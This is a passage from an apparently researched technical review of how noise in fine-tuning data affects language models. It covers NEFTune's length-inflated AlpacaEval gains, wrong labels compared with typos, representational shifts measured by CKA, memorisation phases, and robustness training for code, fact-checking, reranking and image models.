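There are other reasons to doubt that reduced overfitting explains the higher win rates. Overfitting usually gets worse as a model sees the same examples again, so noise should help more in longer training. In fact, it added 14.6 points to the win rate after one pass through Alpaca, 14.3 after three and only 10.7 after nine. (This doesn't rule the explanation out, since language models can memorise some examples after a single reading.)

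Jain and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Their best win rates were 47.8% and 48.0%, slightly below the control's 48.5%, while NEFTune reached 61.9%. The researchers write that they have no "conclusive understanding of why NEFTune works".

### Longer answers and flat multiple-choice scores

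Jain and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on four datasets, with and without noise. The table below gives average answer lengths in characters, and win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Dataset | Responses in the dataset | Model's answers, control → noise | Win rate (%), control → noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 270 | 375 → 1,062 | 29.8 → 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 1,356 | 864 → 1,404 | 70.3 → 79.6 |
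| ShareGPT | 1,277 | 1,011 → 1,497 | 68.7 → 76.3 |
| OpenPlatypus | 649 | 1,101 → 1,694 | 62.0 → 70.6 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Jain and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for the 2024 version of the paper. Adding noise raised the win rate on Alpaca from 29.9% to 65.7%, and neither figure varied by much more than half a percentage point across seeds.

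Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, hardly moved, so they gave no sign of the longer answers.

The noise made answers longer regardless of the training data. It moved the Alpaca model's answers much further from the length of its training responses, but brought the Evol-Instruct model's answers closer to the length of the responses it was trained on. The extra length is therefore hard to explain as a model simply matching the length of its training responses less closely.

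Jain and colleagues also checked whether the extra text was just repetition, and found that repeated word pairs were about as common with noise as without. But they measured only the opening of each answer, with a cut-off of 50 for the Alpaca models, whose answers averaged 169 words when trained with noise. They also generated all the answers with a setting that discourages repetition. The test therefore gives little evidence about repetition later in the answers, where most of the extra text is.

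One of their sample prompts asks for the basics of quantum computing. The control trained on Alpaca answers in three sentences, while the noisy Alpaca model adds fuller explanations and a list of applications. It also wrongly describes entanglement (a link between the states of two particles) as a way to send large amounts of data quickly. The noisy OpenPlatypus model writes that entanglement can transmit information "instantaneously". Entanglement alone can't carry a message, and neither control claimed that it could.

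Two samples prove little, but longer answers give a model more chances to be wrong. A judge may not penalise these errors, as the documentation for tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval* warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

### Whether length explains the preference

Long answers tend to score higher on AlpacaEval, so Jain and colleagues tested whether length alone could produce the same improvement. They took a LLaMA-1 model trained on Alpaca without noise and made it write more, either by asking for longer answers or by preventing it from stopping before 250 tokens.

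| LLaMA-1 trained on Alpaca | Win rate (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 32.4 | 375 |
| Control, told to be "comprehensive" | 42.1 | 495 |
| Control, told to be "long" | 44.8 | 614 |
| Control, told to be both | 48.0 | 621 |
| Control, prevented from stopping early | 38.6 | 1,111 |
| Trained with noise | 62.0 | 1,058 |

They conclude that verbosity alone cannot explain the gains. The table supports this, but it also shows that asking for a long and comprehensive answer produced more than half of the improvement, 15.6 points out of 29.6. The prompted model's answers were still much shorter than those of the model trained with noise, so prompts that produced 1,000-character answers might have closed more of the gap.

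Preventing the model from stopping matched the length, but it is a poor test of whether length matters. A model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably add padding, which a judge has good reason to mark down.

The table lists the 62.0% as GPT-4's score, but the table of noise strengths lists the same figure, to two decimal places, as ChatGPT's, so one of the labels may be wrong. This probably matters little, because the two judges gave similar scores to the LLaMA-2 model trained with noise, 64.7% and 62.6%.

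Comparing noisy models with each other gives better evidence that length alone doesn't explain the win rates. On Alpaca, LLaMA-2's answers averaged 1,062 characters at α = 5 and 820 at α = 15, but ChatGPT gave the two models nearly the same win rate, 62.6% and 61.9%. Noise from a bell-shaped distribution produced even longer answers, averaging 1,371 characters, but a slightly lower win rate of 60.9%.

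The researchers also judged 140 pairs of answers themselves, each with one answer from the noisy LLaMA-2 model and one from its control, in random order. They preferred the noisy model's answer in 88 pairs and the control's in 30, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, the noisy model's win rate was 74.6%. When GPT-4 compared answers from the same two models, the noisy model's win rate was 92.8%.

People also preferred the answers from the model trained with noise, though by a smaller margin than the model judge did. But the annotators had invented the method, and they could have told the answers apart despite the random order because one was usually much longer. Human readers also often prefer longer answers, so this test doesn't separate length from quality either.

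### Length-controlled scores and later tests

In 2024, AlpacaEval gained a correction for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a statistical model to the judge's choices, with three terms that add up to the log-odds of winning:

model quality + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + difficulty of the instruction

φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for a given model. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues then set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate. Suppose the length term is +1.0 and the other two terms add up to −0.8. The raw log-odds are +0.2, a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, they are −0.8, a 31% chance.

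The correction removes most of the reward for verbosity. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when the model was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. With the correction, the range was only 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation between the ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

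The paper gives no corrected score for a NEFTune model, but it includes Alpaca-7B, which writes short answers much like those of NEFTune's control. The correction raised Alpaca-7B's win rate from 2.6% to 5.9% and lowered that of the wordier Guanaco-13B from 3.5% to 3.0%. (These scores are low because the newer version of the benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.) The same correction would therefore probably narrow the gap between NEFTune and its control, though it's hard to say by how much.

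Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) come closest to a test at equal length in *Long Is More for Alignment*. They selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, had GPT-3.5 improve them, and trained three models on the result with and without noise. The win rates below are raw scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model | Average answer length, control → noise | Win rate (%), control → noise |
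|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,732 → 1,801 | 6.00 → 7.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,646 → 1,582 | 8.44 → 8.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,170 → 1,199 | 11.74 → 11.94 |

Here the control already wrote long answers, and noise hardly changed their length. Two of the three models gained almost nothing, but Llama-2-7B gained 1.88 points, nearly a third of its original score, which suggests that noise can sometimes help without adding length. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, noise raised two models' scores by less than 0.2 and lowered the third's by 0.11.

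Shi and colleagues also used NEFTune as a comparison method, on seven datasets with LLaMA-2-7B. On the original AlpacaEval, noise changed the win rate by between −2.6 and +10.1 points, with an average gain of about 3 points, compared with 15 in Jain and colleagues' experiments. On AlpacaEval 2.0, no change was larger than 0.7 points. Most of the datasets were smaller and the learning rate was lower, so these were not exact replications. Still, noise raised the win rate of a model trained on 5,305 selected Alpaca examples by only 5.1 points, from 16.3% to 21.4%, compared with the 35-point gain on the full dataset.

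Jain and colleagues also tried noise with QLoRA, which compresses the model and trains low-rank adapters like those in the experiments on garbled instructions. After one pass through Alpaca, LLaMA-2-7B gained at most 4.7 points with QLoRA, compared with 14.6 when they trained all the weights. Training only adapters may therefore weaken this side effect along with the benefit.

Other researchers have changed the type of noise. *SymNoise* (2023) reports a win rate of 69.0% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, against 64.7% for NEFTune. Both figures come from the original AlpacaEval, which has the same bias towards length. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the noise during training to reduce made-up facts, and reports results that match or beat ordinary fine-tuning.

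A length-controlled score would not fully show how much of NEFTune's gain is real. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the answer length requested. Comparing only answers of similar length, as *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes, is more direct.

*reWordBench* (2025) used a strict version of this check on reward models, which score answers and can help choose the best of several. It trained one reward model to be robust to rewording and kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The answers chosen with the robust model still won 52% to 58% of the comparisons. The same test would be harder to run on the original NEFTune models, because few of the noisy model's answers would be as short as the control's.

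### Toxicity and refusals

Jain and colleagues state that they did not rigorously test toxicity or refusals. This matters most for LLaMA-2-Chat, which its developers had already trained to avoid harmful output. Further fine-tuning on Evol-Instruct raised its win rate from 71.4% to 74.4% without noise and to 81.7% with noise. The researchers warn that the model may have become less able to avoid toxic output, but the win rate doesn't measure this. A proper test would compare refusals between the models fine-tuned with and without noise.

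Shi and colleagues come closest to such a test, reporting a combined "safety and helpfulness" score from TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and a set of ethics questions. Noise changed this score by less than 0.7 points in four of their seven datasets. The score fell by 2.3 and 3.9 points in two others and rose by 9.3 in the last.

That large rise is doubtful because the control for that dataset scored within 0.15 points of the untuned model in five of the six benchmark categories, which is unusual after fine-tuning. The combined score is also weak evidence of how a model itself behaves. Shi and colleagues used ToxiGen as a multiple-choice test of whether a model can recognise hateful statements, whereas Alajrami and colleagues used it to measure how often a model produces them. None of the score's three parts includes harmful requests that a model should refuse.

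## Wrong labels, typos and grammar errors compared inside the model

Wrong target answers usually do more harm than garbled instructions or noisy embeddings, which leave nearly all the target answers correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, from April 2026, compares wrong answers with misspelt and ungrammatical inputs on the same tasks. It also measures how each kind of noise changes a model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and output.

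### Flipped labels and misspelt inputs

The experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion and Llama-2 with 7 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on judging whether a review is positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. For every model and task, they trained one control on clean data and nine versions on noisy data. Each noisy version had one of three kinds of noise in 20%, 30% or 40% of its training examples.

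For label noise, the researchers flipped the sentiment labels and replaced the correct answers and translations with unrelated ones. For typographical noise, they misspelled about a tenth of the words in the input, turning "food" into "fodo". For grammatical noise, they added errors such as "the food were terrible". They tested all the models for a given task on the same 1,000 clean examples. The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation.

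| Task and model | Clean control | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typos | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
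| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

The contrast is clearest in Qwen2's sentiment scores. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced its accuracy to 57.7%, little better than guessing, while putting typos in 40% of the reviews reduced it by 0.2 points. Across all three noise levels, wrong labels lowered 26 of the 27 scores.

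Typos raised only 12 of 27 scores, although the paper states that they mostly improved performance. Grammar errors raised 16. The only consistent gain was Qwen2's on question answering, where all six models with noisy inputs beat the control by 1.6 to 2.7 points. All six were compared with the same control, so a single control run that scored low by chance would produce the same pattern. The researchers suggest that typos made the models more robust, but a test on clean inputs can't show this.

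Perturbing the same percentage of examples can also do different amounts of damage. Typos in 10% of the words in 40% of the examples affect about 4% of all input words, whereas a flipped label makes the whole target wrong. Heavier damage to the inputs might have lowered performance more, although Alajrami and colleagues' models lost little performance when every instruction was damaged.

Wrong labels don't necessarily lower accuracy. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, a model minimizes its average loss on a clearly positive review by giving "positive" a probability of 0.6. It still picks the right label every time, but with much less confidence. However, the margin over the wrong label is narrow, and the choice of which labels to flip can remove it. GPT-2's accuracy was 75.5% in the main experiment, which flipped labels on the examples with the most influence on the model, and 82.3%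 when random labels were flipped instead.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on how consistent the errors are. In a two-label task, every wrong label for a positive review is "negative", while wrong translations are scattered over thousands of unrelated sentences. Khan and Misri (2026) tested this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, using a newer 395-million-parameter model that sorts messages such as support requests. Random errors in 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels lowered its accuracy by 0.2, 3.4 and 8.7 points. When the wrong label was instead the option that clean models most often confused with the correct one, errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. Scattered errors may explain why translation performance fell so little in the April study, but question answering performance fell a lot with scattered errors too.

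### Irregular scores and random seeds

Some of the scores are hard to explain as effects of noise. Llama-2's question-answering score was 79.0 with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. On sentiment, the same model scored 95.1 with 30% of the labels flipped, one point above its clean control. GPT-2's question-answering score rose from 34.9 with 30% typos to 44.0 with 40%, which could be a lucky run or a misprint.

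Chance differences between training runs are the likeliest explanation for Llama-2. The researchers repeated its sentiment training with 40% flipped labels and three other random seeds, and got 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds all gave 94.0% or 94.5%. A score of 27.2% is well below guessing, so that model either preferred the wrong label or often failed to produce a label at all. (Llama-2 scored only 1.1% before fine-tuning, presumably because it didn't answer in the expected form.)

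A single run per condition therefore can't show whether 40% label noise is worse than 30% for Llama-2. The models are also small or old by current standards, and GPT-2 could barely translate even after clean training. The broad contrast between wrong labels and light input noise is much more likely to carry over to current models than any particular score.

### Attention, probes and CKA

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, every token draws information from itself and the tokens before it, in proportions set by attention weights that add up to 1. The researchers measured how far noise moved these weights with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

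Σ a · ln(a/b),

where a is a weight in the clean control and b is the matching weight in the noisy model. If the weights on three tokens change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 = 0.027. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Attention weights in the real models also changed little, and their ranking of tokens hardly moved. The paper infers that noise mainly reshapes the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately. But stable attention weights don't show that the changes happened outside the attention layers, because these weights only determine where information comes from. Other weights in the same layers transform that information, and fine-tuning adjusted those too.

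A probe tests how much a layer's vectors reveal about the right answer. For sentiment, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's vectors and recorded its accuracy. For the other tasks they used the logit lens, which sends a layer's vector to the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. They found where the first correct token ranked among all possible tokens and averaged 1/rank over the examples. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. In most cases the early layers revealed little about the answer and the later ones much more. Flipped sentiment labels moved the probe scores furthest from those of the control.

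Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two models arrange the same examples. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare neural networks. Put the control's vectors into a matrix X, with one row per example, and the noisy model's vectors into a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

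where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the examples in the same way and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

Suppose a layer represents each review with only two numbers, one for sentiment and one for length, and four reviews have the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A second model contains the same information rotated by a quarter turn, with the vectors (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). Each vector is at right angles to its original, so comparing their directions would show no similarity. But the distances between the reviews are the same. The top and bottom of the formula both equal 272, so CKA is 1.

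Uniform scaling, such as doubling every number, also leaves CKA unchanged, but uneven scaling can change it. If the second model halves the sentiment number and doubles the length number, the vectors become (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). CKA falls to 128/272 = 0.47, even though the first number still perfectly separates positive from negative reviews.

In the April study, models trained on clean data with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890 with each other. Noise lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.42. Wrong labels had the largest effect, mostly in the later layers, where the probes found the most information about the task.

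### Changed representations behind unchanged answers

The researchers separated test examples whose predictions changed under label noise from those whose predictions stayed the same. For Qwen2 on sentiment, with 40% of the labels flipped, CKA in the final layer was 0.260 for the changed predictions and 0.612 for the unchanged ones. The model's representations shifted considerably even on examples where its predictions stayed the same, so accuracy understates how much the training changed the model.

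The difference was reversed for Llama-2 on question answering, where CKA was slightly higher for the changed predictions. Some predictions would also have changed without any noise. In Khan and Misri's experiments, pairs of models trained on the same clean data with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of decisions on average, while training with 10% random label errors changed 8.1%.

Internal shifts like these are side effects only if they change the model's behaviour, and a low CKA doesn't show that they do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch, turns one model's representations into the other's. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure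 of Similarity*, showed that CKA itself can change greatly with little change in what a network does. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding irrelevant noise to otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA.

But a model's behaviour can also change while its label stays the same. In the example with uneven scaling, suppose the output stage turns the sentiment number into a probability with the standard logistic function. Halving that number from 2 to 1 lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.73, so the model still outputs "positive" but with less confidence.

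Khan and Misri found a drop in confidence of this kind. With 10% random label errors, accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.9% for the clean model, but average confidence went from 6.6 points above accuracy to 4.6 points below it. Some of that drop may come from a final adjustment of the model's confidence, which used data with the same share of wrong labels.

An internal shift is therefore best treated as a reason to test behaviour more widely. Some evidence suggests that larger shifts go with larger changes in output. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 17 models with and without various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Models in which the prompts altered more layers tended to change their answers more (rank correlation 0.761). The study tested prompts, though, and fine-tuning may differ.

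A high CKA doesn't rule out side effects either. Usama and Chang prove that a small shift lowers CKA at most in proportion to the square of the shift, so when the shift is ten times smaller, the largest possible drop is about a hundred times smaller. The unchanged predictions in the April study don't show whether there were side effects, because the study measured neither confidence nor behaviour on other tasks, which wrong answers in the training data can also change.

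### Fitting, settling and memorising

Comparing finished models leaves open when a model learns the wrong labels. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed BERT through training on a task that involves finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, with up to half of the labels randomly changed. They divided the training into three phases:

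- **Fitting:** the model learns common patterns, and its scores on the training data and on held-out data rise together.
- **Settling:** both scores stay almost flat for several epochs, or passes through the data. The model ignores the wrong labels and keeps giving the correct ones.
- **Memorising:** the model learns the wrong labels individually, so its training score rises while its held-out score falls.

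With 30% of the labels wrong, BERT's held-out score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The wrongly labelled examples also had a higher training loss. For example, if a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and a wrong one 0.01, its loss is 0.02 when the example is labelled correctly and 4.6 when it is labelled wrongly. Grouping the examples by loss alone detected the wrong labels with an F1 score above 90%. A version of BERT without pre-training had no settling phase, which suggests that pre-training helps a model resist scattered errors.

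The phases may explain part of the April results. With 40% wrong targets, GPT-2 lost 64% of its BLEU score after 30 epochs of translation training, while Qwen2 lost 5% after three. More epochs give a model more time to memorise, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Newer experiments have found a similar sequence in small models. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple networks reached their best test accuracy between epochs 3 and 6 and began to memorise wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers using data in which 5% of the sums were wrong. By step 4,000 it predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled problems, although their correct sums never appeared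 in training. After step 5,000 it started to memorise the wrong sums.

Even then, the correct answers remained inside the network. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to a middle layer, it gave the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled problems and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. By the final layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. A probe can therefore find a correct answer that the model no longer gives, so a good probe score is not evidence that the model answers correctly.

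The phases do not always occur in this order. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that two-layer networks learned wrong answers to arithmetic problems slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training. Their experiments used the whole training set for each update, which is very different from ordinary fine-tuning.

Real annotation mistakes are a more practical exception. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained models to find names, using labels with real errors made by experts, paid online workers and automatic tools. They compared these with artificial errors that matched how often each type of label was wrong. The models ignored the artificial errors at first but learned the real ones from the beginning, probably because real mistakes follow patterns. For example, an annotator might repeatedly label "Swiss"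 as a place.

Stopping early therefore helped little. Even when Merdjanovska and colleagues used the clean test set to pick the best epoch, the average F1 rose only from 77.2 to 77.8. Real errors by experts, which made up 5.5% of the labels, lowered F1 from 94.0 to 89.8, while a similar share of artificial errors lowered it only to 93.7. The wrong labels in the April study were also artificial, so its results may understate the harm from an equal share of real errors.

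## The cost on clean inputs in code, fact-checking and image tasks

Training on damaged inputs has done little harm to scores on clean tests so far, but most of those models were trained on general instructions or simple language tasks. When a model is fine-tuned for one demanding job, the usual worry is that it will handle damaged inputs better but clean ones slightly worse. Four studies from 2026 tested models on both kinds of input, and only some found that performance on clean inputs fell.

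### Code models and relative degradation

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five code-writing models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They trained one of them, CodeLlama-7B, at two levels of numerical precision, so their averages cover six fine-tuned models. Each of the 30,087 training examples pairs a request for code with a solution. In the main comparison, they left the solutions intact and perturbed every request, using typos, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back. They then tested the models on 161 Python problems and counted how often the generated code passed each problem's tests.

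Their measure of robustness, relative degradation, is the one Agrawal and colleagues used for prompt repair: the share of its clean score that a model loses on perturbed prompts. Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama-7B solved 28.7% of the problems with clean prompts and 3.2% with perturbed ones. Its relative degradation was (28.7 − 3.2)/28.7, or 88.9%. The averages below show what fine-tuning changed. (The last column averages the six models' own degradation figures.)

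| Six code models | Clean prompts (%) | Perturbed prompts (%) | Relative degradation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 26.1 | 6.2 | 78.2 |
| Tuned on clean requests | 30.9 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Tuned on perturbed requests | 29.9 | 26.8 | 8.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed 65 of the 70 points of degradation, and perturbing the training requests removed fewer than five more. In absolute terms, training on perturbed requests raised scores by half a point on perturbed prompts and lowered them by one point on clean ones.

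The untuned models may have failed on perturbed prompts partly because they did not reliably write working code from instructions. In a small sample of code from one model, CodeGen-2B, an automatic checker found eight syntax errors before fine-tuning and none after either kind of fine-tuning. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it.

Relative degradation can also fall when a model gets worse. After tuning on clean data, StarCoder-1B solved 21.3% of problems with clean prompts and 18.4% with word-level changes to the prompts, a relative degradation of 13.6%. After training on word-level changes, it solved 17.1% with clean prompts and 16.5% with changed ones, which reduced its relative degradation to 3.5%.

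Individual models differ widely from these averages. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of them, did worse on every measure after perturbed tuning than after clean tuning. Its clean score fell from 51.5% to 50.0%, a difference of only two or three problems. Its perturbed score fell from 45.2% to 42.4%, and its degradation rose from 12.2% to 15.2%.

CodeLlama-7B improved most, with degradation falling from 28.3% after clean tuning to 11.2% after tuning on perturbed data, and it accounts for over half of the average benefit. At the lower numerical precision, the same model's degradation fell from 17.4% to 12.0%. Liu and colleagues report only minor variation across five random seeds, but the two clean-tuned versions of this model differ by 11 points, which is a reason to doubt the size of the larger improvement.

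### Fact-checking when the number changes

A small edit to a claim can reverse the right answer in fact-checking, whereas a typo in a request for code doesn't change it. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a claim is true or false, given a passage of evidence. If the unemployment rate in the evidence is 3.5%, changing "3.5%" in the claim to "six percent" makes a true claim false.

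The six kinds of edit were writing digits as words, adding "about", giving a range, negating the number, replacing it with a random one, and masking it with # symbols. Each of the first three had two versions, one that kept the value and one that changed it. Training used equal numbers of original and edited claims.

On unedited claims, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on all six edits was almost as accurate as its clean-trained control. It scored 93.2% on true claims, compared with 95.8% for the control, and 97.4% on false claims, compared with 96.8%. In a test set of 264 true and 615 false claims, it judged seven fewer true claims correctly and four more false ones, a net loss of three correct verdicts out of 879.

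One would expect the shift towards "false" after training on many claims that an edit had made false. But each model came from a single training run, and models trained on five of the six edits scored from 91.7% to 96.2% on the same true claims, so a difference of 2.6 points could easily be chance.

Clean tuning had the opposite effect from the one in the code experiments. When an edit made a true claim false, the untuned model detected the change in 62.8% of responses with a readable verdict. Clean tuning reduced this to 8.7%, and training on all six edits raised it to 97.7%. Aarnes and Setty attribute the drop to the model learning to confirm familiar-looking wording instead of comparing the number with the evidence. The untuned model also wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict, while the tuned models gave only a verdict, which may also have contributed to the drop.

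### Protection that does not carry over

Models trained on one kind of edit often remained vulnerable to another. Each claim was true until an edit made it false. The table shows the percentage of these edited claims that each 8-billion-parameter model correctly called false.

| Training edits | Digits as words | "About" | Range | Negated | Masked | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean control) | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
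| Digits as words | 97.2 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 7.7 | 21.8 | 96.8 |
| Random number | 76.9 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 26.9 | 58.8 | 97.7 |
| Masked | 17.6 | 24.5 | 26.3 | 26.9 | 100.0 | 39.4 |
| All six | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Training on one type of edit helped with some of the others in Aarnes and Setty's tests, although they write that it gives no protection against them. Learning to compare digits with words helped a lot with ranges, random numbers and "about", all of which put a wrong quantity in the claim, but it didn't help with negation. A masked claim such as "a rate of ####" is incomplete rather than false, so a model can only learn from examples that it should answer "false". A model trained on the other five edits gave that answer for just 13.4% of masked claims.

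Some of the apparent protection came from rejecting true claims along with false ones. The model trained on random numbers, which always made the claim false, accepted only 18.4% of true claims whose number had been replaced with a correct range, such as "25–35 million" for 30 million. Its clean control accepted 95.3%. The problem was barely visible in accuracy on unedited true claims, which was 94.7% for this model and 95.8% for the control.

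Accuracy fell more when the number changed in the evidence instead of the claim. On 11,887 such examples from the VitaminC dataset, the model trained on all six edits scored 78.4%, compared with 91.0% for the untuned model. The trained model accepted evidence of "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because the two numbers were close. Aarnes and Setty did not run the clean-trained control on this test, so the drop may come from fine-tuning in general and not from the edits. Training on both datasets together removed the drop and gave about 98% accuracy on each.

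Protection was similarly narrow in models that score text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Against rerankers trained on typos and word edits, an attacker needed an average of 270 edits to push an irrelevant passage to the top, up from 122, counting each failed attack as 512. But inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage still raised its score 23.0% of the time, slightly more than the 21.1% for the control. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2% but made the typo attack a little easier. In reward models, however, training on insertions also gave some protection against edits.

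### Models that kept or improved their clean scores

Tamber and colleagues combined several kinds of perturbation and found almost no drop in performance on clean text. Their method penalizes the model whenever a typo, a swapped word or an inserted sentence raises a text's score. It also applies the kind of adversarial embedding shift Bai and colleagues used, and keeps training on the clean examples.

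| Model | Clean held-out loss, control → combined | Average benchmark score, control → combined |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (finds passages) | 0.879 → 0.866 | 57.0 → 57.7 |
| Reranker | 0.660 → 0.640 | 61.5 → 62.4 |
| Reward model | 0.184 → 0.177 | 63.3 → 62.9 |

The lower losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers tried several strengths of each type of perturbation and chose a medium one that gave the lowest loss on this same held-out data. That choice alone should lower the loss somewhat. The benchmarks are a fairer test, and the reward model scored slightly lower on them. In all three models, the embedding shift alone lowered the loss at least as much as the full combination did, so the typos and insertions may have added robustness without helping on clean text.

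A model can get worse on one benchmark even when its average score improves. At the highest strength of embedding shift, the retriever's average benchmark score was 57.3, still above the control's 57.0. But its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, dropped from 51.6 to 42.5, and gains on other tests offset the drop.

Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, report gains on every benchmark for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They trained a second model to edit the images. In one example, the question asked about the positions of a phone and a bottle, and the editing model added a canister near them. The editing model received its full reward when the edit led to two wrong answers in a row and left the objects in the question largely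 intact. They then trained the question-answering model on the edited images, rewarding correct answers, and ran the whole cycle three times.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Clean-trained control | Fixed set of distractions | Three adversarial rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 20.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 25.3 |
| MMStar (general image questions) | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 67.7 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
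| BLINK (visual perception) | 54.1 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 55.9 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |

The largest gain, on MMMU, is also the least certain. The development set has 150 questions, so the rise from 20.7% to 25.3% is only seven more correct answers. Most of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The untuned model scored below that, which suggests that it often gave its answer in a form the scoring didn't accept. Training rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, so better formatting might account for part of the gain. Scores on the other four benchmarks were 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than the control's, which is at least good evidence that the training didn't seriously reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

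Clean tuning again produced much of the gain on HRBench-4K, a robustness test with questions about detailed high-resolution images. It raised accuracy from 64.1% to 71.8%, compared with 72.4% after three adversarial rounds. The adversarial rounds added more on VStar, which tests fine spatial detail. Accuracy there was 71.0% before tuning, 74.8% after clean tuning and 80.3% after the adversarial rounds.

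### Possible reasons for the split

The four studies differ in many ways, so comparing their results can't isolate a cause. But there is evidence for some possible causes within individual studies.

| Study | Clean result against the control | Do edits change the right answer? | Clean examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1.0 point lower on average | No | None in the main comparison |
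| Aarnes and Setty | 3 fewer correct of 879 | Often | Half |
| Tamber and colleagues | Lower loss, benchmarks −0.4 to +0.9 | No | Throughout |
| Bao and colleagues | 0.6 to 4.0 points higher | No, with a check | None (edited images only) |

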